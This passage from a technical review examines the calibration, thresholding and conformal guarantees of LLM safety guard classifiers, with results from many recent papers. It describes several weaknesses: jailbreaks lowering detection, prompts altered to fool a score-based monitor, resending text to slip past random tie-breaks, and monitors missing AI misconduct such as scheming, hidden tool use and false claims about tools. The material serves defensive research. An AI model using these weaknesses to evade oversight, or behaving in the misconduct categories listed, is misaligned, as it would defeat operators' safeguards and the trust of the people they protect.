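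ECE = sum over bins of (prompts in bin / all prompts) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The table shows the calculation for an invented guard and 1,000 prompts.

| Confidence | Prompts | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 0.5 |
| 70–90% | 200 | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| 90–100% | 700 | 98% | 88% | 10 points | 7.0 |

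The ECE is 9.5%. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the guard makes 84 mistakes with very high confidence. An operator who sent only uncertain cases to human reviewers would miss all 84.

A single expected calibration error (ECE) can hide large differences between harmful and harmless items. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models as moderators and calculated ECE separately for each class. Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged almost everything, had an ECE of 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones.

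### Good ranking with a badly placed threshold

Suppose a guard gives every permitted prompt a score below 0.04 and every prohibited prompt a score between 0.06 and 0.40. It ranks them perfectly and would make no errors with a threshold of 0.05, but at the usual default of 0.5 it would pass every prohibited prompt.

Real guards show milder versions of this problem. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which covers Southeast Asian languages and cultures, measured guards' F1 scores at different thresholds. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of prohibited items caught, or one minus the false-pass rate). For ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3, F1 was highest at a threshold of about 0.1.

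Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, report both F1 at a threshold of 0.5 and a ranking score that averages precision over all thresholds. On one set of replies, ShieldGemma 2B scored 90.9 out of 100 for ranking but only 26.2 for F1. On ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts, Qwen3Guard 8B had a higher ranking score than Lek and colleagues' own guard (89.8 against 84.5) but a lower F1 (68.9 against 77.6).

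Better probability estimates can also come with worse ranking of safe and unsafe inputs. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) compared wordings of the instruction given to seven models that classify images and text. For two models, the wording with the best probability estimates on the training data ranked unsafe inputs below safe ones more often than above them. Its estimates scored best because its mistakes were less confident than those of a typical wording, even though it made more of them.

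An operator can use labelled examples from its own traffic, or perhaps paraphrases of known prohibited requests, to correct a badly placed threshold but not a bad ranking.

### Nine guard models on twelve benchmarks

The main early evidence on guard calibration comes from *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, ICLR 2025), which tested nine guards on twelve public benchmarks. Average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% for guards judging prompts and from 11.4% to 28.0% for guards judging replies. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence, far more often than their accuracy justified.

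ECE varied widely between the benchmarks behind these averages. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation data and 68.1% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. An operator who had tested it only on the moderation data would not have known how poorly calibrated it was on HarmBench.

Jailbreaks generally made calibration worse for prompts than for replies. Liu, Huang and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks change the wording of prompts more than they change the replies. On one set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

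If the F1 and ECE figures are based on the same labels, overconfidence cannot explain most of the 34.9-point ECE. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence cannot add more to ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. At least 21 points must therefore come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied. Many of the jailbreaks that WildGuard caught probably scored only moderately above 0.5, so an operator who raised the threshold to reduce false blocks could let them through.

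Calibration also depended on which model had written the replies. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on replies from Qwen and 39.4% on replies from Zephyr. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 9.2% on Qwen to 37.3% on Koala. An operator that upgrades its main model may therefore need to choose the gate's threshold again, even if users ask the same questions.

One cause may be that guards meant to judge replies also react to the prompt. Liu, Huang and colleagues replaced replies with a blank space, which cannot be harmful. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank reply an average 63% probability of being safe after a safe prompt, but 16% after an unsafe one. Lek and colleagues tested real replies and found that Qwen3Guard flagged the same safe reply 42 percentage points more often after an unsafe prompt than after a safe one. A gate with this fault would block many of the model's own refusals, which does little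 damage, but it would also block harmless answers to alarming questions.

### What recalibration repairs

Liu, Huang and colleagues tried to correct the probabilities without retraining the guards. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores behind the two labels by a constant T, chosen using labelled data. A T above 1 moves every probability towards 50%. Contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data, divides the guard's probabilities by those it gives for a blank input, to remove a built-in preference for one label.

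| Guard | Items judged | ECE before | After temperature scaling | After contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Prompts | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Prompts | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| WildGuard | Prompts | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | Replies | 17.8% | 14.6% | 26.5% |
| MD-Judge | Replies | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% |

Contextual calibration helped most guards on prompts, and temperature scaling helped most guards on replies. Each method made some guards worse, and no guard's average calibration error fell below 11%.

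With two labels, temperature scaling cannot change the order of the scores or move a score across 0.5, so a gate at the default threshold makes the same decisions as before. Contextual calibration also preserves the order, but it multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by a constant, which has the same effect as moving the threshold. WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so after contextual calibration it flags any prompt to which it originally gave more than a 0.5% probability of being unsafe. That explains why its ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench, where every prompt is harmful, and rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's mixed data.

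Hu had much more success with temperature scaling, which reduced the ECE of six general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Hu chose T on half of the test items and measured the result on the other half, whereas Liu, Huang and colleagues chose it on one small benchmark and applied it to all the others. Different models may explain part of the contrast, but the results are consistent with the right correction for one set of prompts often being wrong for another.

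### Newer guards and balanced tests

Lek and colleagues changed how a guard produces its score. Their LLaDA-Guard hides some words of a prompt or reply and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. The difference between the two results estimates the log-likelihood ratio, which the best possible gate would use to make its decisions.

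LLaDA-Guard's average ECE over seven data sets outside its training data was 8.75%, compared with 9.5% for Llama Guard 3, 10.9% for WildGuard and 13.8% for Qwen3Guard 8B. The lead over Llama Guard 3 is small, and LLaDA-Guard's ECE varied from 1.9% on one data set to 16.0% on another. WildGuard was also the best prompt classifier in the earlier tests by Liu, Huang and colleagues, who reported an ECE of 14.4% for it. The same guard scored 10.9% on the newer mix of tests without any changes, so the drop from 14.4% to 8.75% does not measure two years of progress.

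Lek and colleagues also counted overconfident errors, the share of all examples that a guard gets wrong with a confidence above 90%. The invented guard in the first table would have a rate of 8.4%. LLaDA-Guard had one of the lowest rates, while Qwen3Guard made substantially more of these errors despite its excellent ranking. This rate is more useful than ECE to an operator who plans to have people review uncertain cases, because their review would miss these errors.

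Safety-Flag measures false blocks and false passes separately. Hu took about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, half of them harmful and half harmless, and gave the same items to every system. The harmless items are needed because a model that flagged everything would get a perfect score on harmful items alone. Llama-3.1-8B came close to flagging everything. It blocked 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B blocked only 10% of harmless items but missed 54% of harmful ones. But it had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the five models in the main ranking.

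Dedicated guards blocked fewer harmless items on average than the general-purpose models did, and their probabilities matched their accuracy more closely. However, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Many of ShieldGemma's misses occurred because its policy covers only four types of harm, and recalibration would not fix those.

Hu calculates which model would minimise an operator's loss at different rates of harmful content, and favours OLMo-2 when such content is rare. The comparison omits the option of having no gate. If 1% of items are harmful and both errors are weighted equally, the loss per item is about 0.10 with OLMo-2 and 0.01 if everything is passed. At 100 prohibited requests per million, with a false pass weighted 10,000 times as heavily as a false block, Qwen2.5-32B would do best, with a loss of about 0.27 per request against 1 with no gate.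 Its false-block rate of 19% would still be too high for a general chatbot, although ordinary traffic should contain fewer borderline items than these benchmarks.

### Comparing guards at the same false-block rate

One guard can catch more prohibited requests than another because its scores are better or because its threshold is lower. Only better scores are a reason to prefer it, since an operator can lower the threshold of any guard that exposes its scores.

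Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, compared 14 guards on 79,331 samples and ranked them by recall, arguing that missing harmful content is worse than flagging safe content. Qwen Guard came first with 84.0% recall, ahead of Nemotron Safety with 77.3%. The ranking did not include false-block rates, but the published precision, recall and numbers of safe and unsafe samples imply that Qwen Guard blocked about 46% of the safe samples and Nemotron about 31%.

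Qwen Guard labels text "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe, but also report results with it counted as safe. Blocking a random 62% of "controversial" samples would lower Qwen Guard's false-block rate to Nemotron's.

| Guard and setting | Prohibited samples caught | Permitted samples blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard, all "controversial" blocked | 84.0% | about 46% |
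| Nemotron Safety | 77.3% | about 31% |
| Qwen Guard, 62% of "controversial" blocked | about 70% | about 31% |
| Qwen Guard, no "controversial" blocked | 46.8% | about 7% |

At the matched rate, Nemotron leads by about seven points, so the published ranking could be an effect of where the thresholds lie. This calculation does not prove that Nemotron is the better guard, because Qwen Guard's underlying probabilities might allow a better trade-off than random choice. Any ranking based on these data is also limited because all the safe samples come from one source and were labeled using an automatic toxicity score.

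Other evaluations have the same gap. *False Floors* (2026) found that, of 44 models, the one with the fewest harmful answers refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. A test with only harmful requests would not measure those refusals.

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a guard and ran it with and without written reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning made the guard more accurate overall. But when they set both versions to block at most 1% of safe items, the guard caught 13.8% of unsafe items with reasoning, compared with 40.0% without it.

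At its default threshold, the reasoning version caught 76.9%, but its false-block rate was 15.3%. Reasoning pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, including those for wrong verdicts. In one example, the model's estimated probability that a safe prompt was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. No threshold can separate such a mistake from a correct flag with the same score. Chegini and colleagues found that combining the scores from both modes kept the benefits of each.

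*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found the same pattern in a guard that judges text and images. That guard placed 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1 and kept only about a tenth of its recall at a false-block rate of 1%. Na's own guard, which gives a verdict without reasoning, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. When it checked replies sentence by sentence, at a threshold chosen to stop harmful ones early, it interrupted 28.5% of harmless replies.

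Matching false-alarm rates is meaningful only if researchers say which permitted items they used to measure them. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared monitors with a model's own refusals, with false-alarm rates matched on 536 harmless prompts. With all 536, the monitors had no general advantage. When the rates were matched only on the prompts written to look alarming, some monitors beat the refusals by a wide margin.

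Reported error rates can be wrong. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) rechecked published results for 21 classifiers and found that the code had interpolated error rates between thresholds instead of counting decisions. Counting decisions changed the false-block rate for 19 of the classifiers, in one case from 50.0% to 1.5%.

### Misbehaviour absent from training

Commercial guards are trained on so much safety data that researchers can rarely be sure a test is new to them. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own guards on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of misbehaviour. Their benchmark, MOOD, tests whether the guards still recognise those kinds. They set every threshold to wrongly block 1% of safe conversations like those in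 the training data.

A guard based on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the familiar kinds, but an average of 31.3% across the seven new kinds. The table shows how much the result varied and the effect of adding two out-of-distribution detectors, which look for text unlike the training data.

| Kind of misbehaviour | Guard alone | Guard with both detectors |
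|---|---|---|
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Average of these seven | 31.3% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues added a weighted detector score to the guard's score, giving the detectors as much weight as they could without reducing recall on familiar unsafe conversations. One detector uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. The other uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the guard's internal activations are from those for safe training conversations, adjusted for how much those activations normally vary.

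Jailbreaks are the most relevant test for a gate on requests, and they showed the largest gain. The other six sets test whether a monitor detects misconduct by the model itself. The jailbreaks came from existing collections, and nobody adapted them to the detectors as a human red-teamer would.

Adding the detectors helped more than using a larger guard. A 1.5-billion-parameter guard with both detectors averaged 29.9% on the seven new kinds, slightly more than the 28.5% of a 32-billion-parameter guard without them. More varied training data had uneven effects. When Feng and colleagues trained the Gemma guard on six kinds and tested it on the seventh, recall was 82% on scheming but only 2% on insecure code.

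The detectors also flagged harmless but unfamiliar text. Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, which the training data lacked. The guard alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised this to 10.9%, adding Mahalanobis distance to 98.4%, and adding both to 97.8%. A gate with both detectors would have blocked nearly all of these safe conversations while meeting its 1% target on the test data.

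If 1% of permitted traffic were in Swahili, the guard with both detectors would have an overall false-block rate of about 2%. For that rate, Feng and colleagues report recall only as an average that includes the familiar kinds of misbehaviour. By this measure, the detectors raised recall from 38.8% to 45.7%, but the guard alone reached 44.1% when its threshold allowed 2% false blocks, so most of the detectors' advantage would disappear.

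Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's reference data reduced its false-block rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%, with no loss of average recall. The fix takes few examples, but an operator would first have to learn which group the gate is wrongly blocking, either by reviewing flagged conversations or by hearing from affected users. Each new language, profession or file format could require the same steps.

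## Statistical guarantees for the threshold

An operator can choose a gate's threshold so that one error rate stays below a stated limit, usually by split conformal calibration. The operator sets some labelled examples aside, trains the classifier without them, and uses them only to choose the threshold. The guarantee holds for any classifier, even a poor or overconfident one, provided the examples set aside and the new inputs are exchangeable.

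### A threshold from ten scores

Suppose an operator has ten prohibited requests that the classifier did not see in training, with these scores:

0.31, 0.44, 0.52, 0.58, 0.63, 0.71, 0.77, 0.84, 0.90, 0.96

Suppose an eleventh prohibited request arrives. If all eleven are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new request is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the ranking. It therefore has a 1/11 chance (about 9.1%) of scoring below 0.31 and passing a gate that suppresses every score of 0.31 or more. Raising the threshold to 0.44 doubles that chance to 2/11.

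In general, a threshold at the k-th lowest of n scores limits the chance of a false pass to k / (n + 1). To keep that chance at or below a target α, the operator uses the largest whole number k that does not exceed α(n + 1).

This probability averages over both which ten examples the operator happened to collect and which request arrives next. Once the operator has collected the examples, the gate's false-pass rate is fixed, and it may be higher than 9.1%. With a continuous score, there is a 39% chance that it is higher, and a 5% chance that it is above 26%. The gate applies the same threshold to every later request, so an unlucky set of examples affects all of them.

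An operator may prefer a guarantee about its own gate. If it sets the threshold at the lowest score among n prohibited examples, the probability that the gate's true false-pass rate exceeds ε is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. The table gives the minimum number of prohibited examples needed for each kind of guarantee.

| Limit on the false-pass rate | Examples for a limit on average | Examples for 95% confidence in one gate |
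|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

With fewer than 999 examples and a target of 0.1%, k rounds down to zero, and the only threshold that meets the target suppresses everything. With exactly 999, the threshold depends on the lowest score. If an annotator has labelled one harmless question as prohibited, the threshold may fall to that question's score and the gate may block much ordinary traffic. An operator with 9,999 examples can use the tenth-lowest score instead, so a few bad labels have less effect.

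The examples also have to resemble the requests future users send. A bound calculated from a thousand paid testers' prompts applies to more prompts from the same testers, but it may not hold for other users.

A low limit on false passes can cause many false blocks, even with enough data. The gate in the running example passes 5% of prohibited requests and blocks 0.1% of permitted ones. If the scores for both kinds of request are normally distributed with equal spread, reducing false passes to 0.1% raises false blocks to 5%, or 50,000 per million permitted requests.

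### Pooled and separate calibration

ECO, the unlearning method that corrupts flagged prompts, can set its threshold by conformal calibration. Liu and colleagues pool the forget and retain examples. They score each example as one minus the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label, and take a high quantile of these scores as the cut-off. For a new prompt, they form a set of the labels whose scores are within the cut-off, and corrupt the prompt if the set contains "forget".

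The guarantee is marginal: it averages over both classes. The set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, but the errors can all fall in one class. If α is 5% and the forget class makes up 10% of the examples, the false-pass rate could be 50%, because errors on half the forget class are errors on only 5% of all examples. In general, the false-pass rate can be as high as α divided by the share of forget examples, up to 100%. If 100 requests per million are prohibited, a gate could pass all of them and easily meet a 5% limit on overall errors.

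The pooled guarantee does not limit false blocks either. When the classifier is uncertain about a prompt from the retain set, the prediction set may contain both labels. This is not an error under the guarantee, because the true label is included, but ECO still corrupts the prompt. Liu and colleagues chose between conformal calibration and simple tuning by how well each performed, so their measured error rates are better evidence than the guarantee.

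An operator can avoid the averaging by calibrating on one class at a time.

| Calibration examples | Error rate with a limit | Error rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| Both classes, pooled | Average rate of excluding the true label | False passes if prohibited examples are rare, and false blocks |
| Permitted requests only | False blocks | False passes |
| Prohibited requests only | False passes | False blocks |

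In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) use one model to reword a person's instructions for another model that moves a robot. Rewording sometimes makes the robot perform worse, so the system uses the new wording only if its predicted benefit exceeds a threshold. The researchers set this threshold using only cases where rewording had done harm, which limits the share of harmful rewordings that get through. Calibrating on prohibited requests limits false passes in the same way.

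An operator can also calibrate separately on prohibited and permitted requests. Suppose the ten prohibited examples require a threshold no higher than 0.31, while a limit on false blocks requires one no lower than 0.45. No threshold meets both limits, so the operator has to relax one or find a better way to judge requests that score between 0.31 and 0.45, such as a larger classifier or a human reviewer.

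### Limiting false blocks

Permitted examples are much easier to collect than prohibited ones. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, calibrate three classifiers on 2,000 legitimate emails and test them on a mixture of legitimate emails, phishing and spam. For each new email x they calculate

p(x) = (1 + number of legitimate emails scoring at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

If 14 of the 2,000 legitimate emails score at least as high as the new one, p is 15/2,001, or 0.75%, and a system with a 1% limit flags the email. This p-value measures how unusual the score would be for a legitimate email, not the probability that the email is legitimate.

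The table compares this rule with a threshold tuned on separate validation data. Both aimed to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails.

| Classifier | Threshold | Legitimate emails flagged | Phishing and spam caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | Tuned | 0.8% | 99.6% |
| BERT, trained for the task | Conformal | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Tuned | 4.0% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Conformal | 0.8% | 87.5% |
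| GPT-4o | Tuned | 1.5% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o | Conformal | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different scores and GPT-4o only 10, so many emails received the same score. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the scores, produced the same decisions for both models as the tuned threshold.

Claude's tuned threshold flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails, probably because of tied scores, since a cut-off equal to a common score flags every email with that score. Chance cannot explain a rate this high, because a threshold that flagged at most 1% of the 1,705 legitimate emails in the validation data should not flag 4% of similar ones. If ties are the cause, an ordinary threshold that counted them correctly would have avoided much of the excess. Bista and colleagues note that a threshold chosen with hindsight could match the conformal one, because conformal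 calibration does not improve the ranking.

Ties also explain GPT-4o's poor result. Moving the threshold to the next score would have taken the false-alarm rate over the limit, so it stayed where the model missed 44% of phishing and spam. Averaging three runs with random variation produced 105 different scores, and the system then caught 73.2% while flagging 0.5% of legitimate emails. Breaking ties at random raised the catch rate to 80.0%, but 17.2% of decisions then depended on the random draw. In those cases, a user might get past a gate by sending the same text again.

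The size of the calibration set affected the consistency of the error rate more than its average. When calibrated on 100 legitimate emails, the BERT system had an average false-alarm rate of 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation was 0.2 points. Bista and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 emails.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* gives a high-probability bound for a threshold calibrated on m safe examples. If the threshold aims for a false-block rate of q, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true rate is at most

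q + √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

With 2,000 examples, a 1% target and δ at 5%, the bound is 4.0%. It is loose because it holds for every possible threshold at once. An exact calculation for the conformal threshold gives about 1.4%.

The p-values can also support graded responses. Bista and colleagues propose sending emails with p below 10% to an analyst and those below 1% to a specialist, and automatically blocking those below 0.5%. Each threshold's limit on false alarms covers that response and all stricter ones combined. A chatbot operator could likewise use a weaker model for moderately unusual requests and refuse the most unusual ones, with a known limit on how many permitted requests receive each treatment.

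### Limiting selective risk

A limit on the false-pass rate does not determine what share of the answered requests are prohibited, because that share also depends on prevalence. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) bounds a quantity equivalent to selective risk. Its gate sends some inputs to a simple model instead of an accurate but complex one, and the bound limits the share of those inputs on which the simple model does unacceptably worse. For a gate on requests, this corresponds to the share of prohibited requests among those that the full model answers.

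The guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ over the calibration data, so it applies to the particular gate in use. It uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact upper limit for a binomial proportion. If the gate passes 300 calibration examples and none are violations, the true violation rate among passed requests is below 0.76% with 90% confidence. If 100 of every million live requests are prohibited, that limit is 76 times the violation rate without a gate. The calibration examples must also contain the same proportion of prohibited requests as live traffic, so a benchmark in which half the requests are prohibited cannot be used for calibration.

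The way Uddin and colleagues search for a threshold weakens their guarantee. They start with the threshold that sends the most inputs to the simple model, then tighten it until the bound is low enough, so an unsafe gate has several chances to pass by luck. Testing in a fixed order removes the need for a correction, as they argue, only if the search starts from a strict threshold and stops at the first failure. An operator can use that order or divide δ among the tests, as Geifman and El-Yaniv do.

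Uddin and colleagues also show that this kind of threshold bound does not require accurate probabilities. Recalibrating the gate's scores cut expected calibration error from 0.18 to 0.06, and the violation rate stayed under control. The share of inputs sent to the simple model changed by at most 2.5 percentage points, and ranking quality affected that share much more. They conclude that probability calibration affects efficiency and the stability of the threshold, but not validity.

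A rank-based threshold depends only on the order of the scores, so the small changes in efficiency presumably come from recalibration methods that merge scores into ties or change their order. All these tests used tables of numbers, such as the settings and accuracy of machine-learning models, so they don't show how well the method works on prompts.

### Paraphrases as calibration data

Harmless requests can fail a gate because of their wording. *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, ICML 2026) audited five guards: Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4. The audit started from 150 harmless prompts in two collections designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. At their default thresholds, the guards rejected between 5% and 92% of harmless paraphrases.

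Punjabi's remedy, paraphrase-conformal calibration, sets a separate threshold for each prompt. It assumes that a harmless prompt is exchangeable with its harmless paraphrases. For example, if an operator had nine paraphrases of a harmless prompt, the original would have a 10% chance of getting the highest of the ten scores. Flagging only prompts that score higher than all their paraphrases would limit false blocks to 10%. The guarantee is exact for any classifier, but it fails if the paraphrases differ systematically from the prompts people write.

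After calibration, the guards blocked 11–23% of harmless content, up to 7.7 times less than before. The share of jailbreaks they caught on JailbreakBench, a public test collection, also fell, from 36–100% to 10–42%.

Llama Guard 4 kept a detection rate of 42%, while the other four fell to between 10% and 14%. Those four flagged jailbreaks about as often as harmless prompts, which is little better than flagging at random. This may be because the test compares a prompt with its paraphrases. If a request is harmful in any wording, the paraphrases may score just as high, so the original does not stand out. Punjabi suggests using the method to diagnose whether a guard responds consistently to paraphrases. These results support that use better than they support using it as a gate.

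### When requests change

If the total variation distance between the distributions of calibration requests and new requests of the same class is ε, a limit of α on the error probability becomes α + ε, because a shift of that size can raise the probability of any event by at most ε.

If an operator has limited false blocks to 1% and 3% of permitted traffic then switches to an unfamiliar language, the limit rises to 4%. The actual false-block rate can come close to this worst case. In the earlier Swahili example, 1% of permitted traffic changed, and the false-block rate of the guard with both detectors rose from 1% to about 2%.

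For false passes, the distance can approach 1, because everyone who sends prohibited requests can adopt a new jailbreak at once. The limit then exceeds 100%, so it doesn't constrain the false-pass rate. New jailbreaks are also a problem in practice. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors trained at one time perform poorly against later exploits.

Milder changes in the data can also push the false-positive rate above its limit. Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from Enron, the former energy company, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. It then flagged 2.1% of legitimate emails from SpamAssassin, a public collection. GPT-4o flagged 1.7% when calibrated on SpamAssassin and tested on Enron. Claude stayed below 1% whichever of the two collections it was calibrated on. Some of BERT's excess may be due to chance, since it flagged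 1.1% even when the calibration and test emails both came from SpamAssassin.

### Detecting an unfamiliar jailbreak method

An operator that cannot guarantee the error rate on a new jailbreak may still be able to detect that one has appeared. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, test whether a series of attack prompts comes from any known source, meaning a known attack method applied to a particular model. Their detector, Persist-3, works as follows:

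1. Take the main model's internal representation of each prompt and reduce it to at most 32 numbers.
2. Measure its distance from the prompts of each known source, and convert the distance into a conformal p-value for that source.
3. For each source, average −log p over the last ten prompts. A high average is evidence that the prompts do not come from that source.
4. Take the lowest of these averages, and raise an alarm if it stays above a threshold for three steps in a row.

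The detector takes the lowest average, so it raises no alarm if the recent prompts match at least one known source. A test that required them to match every known source would raise an alarm on every known attack, because each attack differs from the others.

Qian and colleagues need calibration prompts labelled by source, but they do not need to know whether each new attack succeeded. Their proof assumes that prompts are independent draws from one source until the attacker switches to another. An attacker who responds to refusals breaks that assumption. Each p-value has a valid conformal guarantee for one new prompt, but the guarantee does not automatically extend to a long series of prompts, because the p-values reuse the same calibration data.

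The researchers held out one of eleven attack methods at a time and switched to it halfway through a series of 1,000 prompts. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of these switches. SR-DKW, a second detector that accumulates evidence over the whole series, detected 64.8%. Neither raised an alarm in any of 1,835 series from a single known source, and both raised alarms in fewer than 1% of series that switched between known sources. Detection rates were higher for attacks farther from every known source (correlation 0.98).

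These results are stronger evidence for Persist-3 than its formal detection guarantee. With ten known sources and 999 calibration prompts for each, the guarantee gives no positive lower bound on detection when the threshold is high enough for the theorem to limit false alarms to 1% at a given step. This is true even for an attack that gets the smallest possible p-value for every source.

Qian and colleagues then replayed recorded attacks against two existing jailbreak defences. After an alarm, the system escalated every later prompt in the series, for example by sending it to a stricter review.

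| Defence | Successful attacks stopped, alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

The gains are based on the assumption that escalation always prevents the harmful reply. They also required extra interventions on 8% to 16% of the prompts in series with an unseen attack. Every 100 extra interventions stopped only five to eight more successful attacks.

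The method is designed for a series of only attack prompts, but nearly all of a real gate's traffic is harmless. An operator could apply it to suspicious accounts, but would first have to identify them. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* addresses mixed traffic by testing whether a whole batch of prompts differs from harmless traffic, and identifies the dilution of attacks by harmless prompts as one of the main difficulties.

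### Monitoring and recalibrating in use

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, monitors a classifier's scores without labels. The monitor compares the last 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones. It raises an alarm when the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, is too high.

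Leong tested four classifiers on five kinds of change, in 800 runs. A run counted as a success if the monitor raised an alarm after the change and none on a matching series without a change. The monitor succeeded in 86.8% of runs. With a window of 100, it took an average of about 40 prompts to detect the change. Every run eventually produced an alarm, and the failures were false alarms.

The changes were large, however. Each series began with harmless prompts and then switched to mostly harmful ones. In simulations with a smaller share of harmful prompts, the KS monitor detected 80% of changes only when that share reached 20%. CUSUM, a monitor that accumulates small differences over time, detected the same proportion at a 4% share, after about 930 prompts. Even 4% is 400 times the prevalence in the running example.

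Varied but harmless traffic can also trigger alarms. The KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on traffic from five sources, including code and creative writing. An operator would have to calibrate the alarm on a realistic mixture of its own traffic.

A monitor based on the gate's own scores is weakest against attacks designed to fool that gate. Leong used 22 prompts altered so that one classifier would score them as safe. The monitor on that classifier missed the change in 38 of 40 runs because the scores looked like those of ordinary harmless prompts. Another classifier gave most of these prompts high scores, so comparing two classifiers can reveal some attacks that neither monitor would find alone.

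After an alarm, Leong tries to repair the threshold by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new traffic. The weights come from a small classifier trained to distinguish old prompts from new ones. In theory, this restores the conformal guarantee if the weights are accurate and the correct label for any given text has not changed. The method needs labels for the old examples but not for the new ones.

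For three of the four safety classifiers, the small classifier separated old examples from new ones perfectly. Every old example then received the same minimum weight, so reweighting had almost no effect, without any sign that it had failed. On reworded harmful prompts, Llama Guard 3's prediction sets contained the true label only 17.5% of the time, compared with a target of 90%. Reweighting raised this to 19%.

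On a collection of real jailbreaks, reducing each prompt's representation to 32 numbers before calculating the weights raised the share of sets containing the true label from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3, and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not repeat this test on reworded prompts. These improvements are only empirical, because the calibration examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, which violates the assumptions behind the guarantee.

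Leong leaves to future work an online method that Gibbs and Candès published in 2021, which does not require exchangeability. It adjusts the target after each labelled example:

new α = old α + γ × (target − error)

The error is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the size of the adjustment. The average error approaches the target over a long series, even if an adversary chooses the inputs. To control false passes with this method, an operator would need to know about every prohibited request, including those the gate let through, and operators rarely have that information.

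The gate can also meet its target on average over the long run and still behave unacceptably for long periods. Suppose the target is 0.1% and γ is 0.01. One false pass would push α below zero, and the gate would then suppress everything until about 900 more prohibited requests had arrived. If 100 in every million requests are prohibited, it would suppress about nine million requests. A smaller γ would avoid this, but the gate would respond more slowly to a real change.

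Changes to the scoring system can also invalidate a threshold. Bista and colleagues recommend freezing each new version of a classifier, scoring a fresh set of legitimate examples and recalculating the threshold before using it. Leong found that three reasoning models returned no valid safety scores in 100 attempts each when limited to 16 tokens of output. Software that treated a missing score as safe would then pass every request, so a gate should count missing scores as failures.

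### Formal verification

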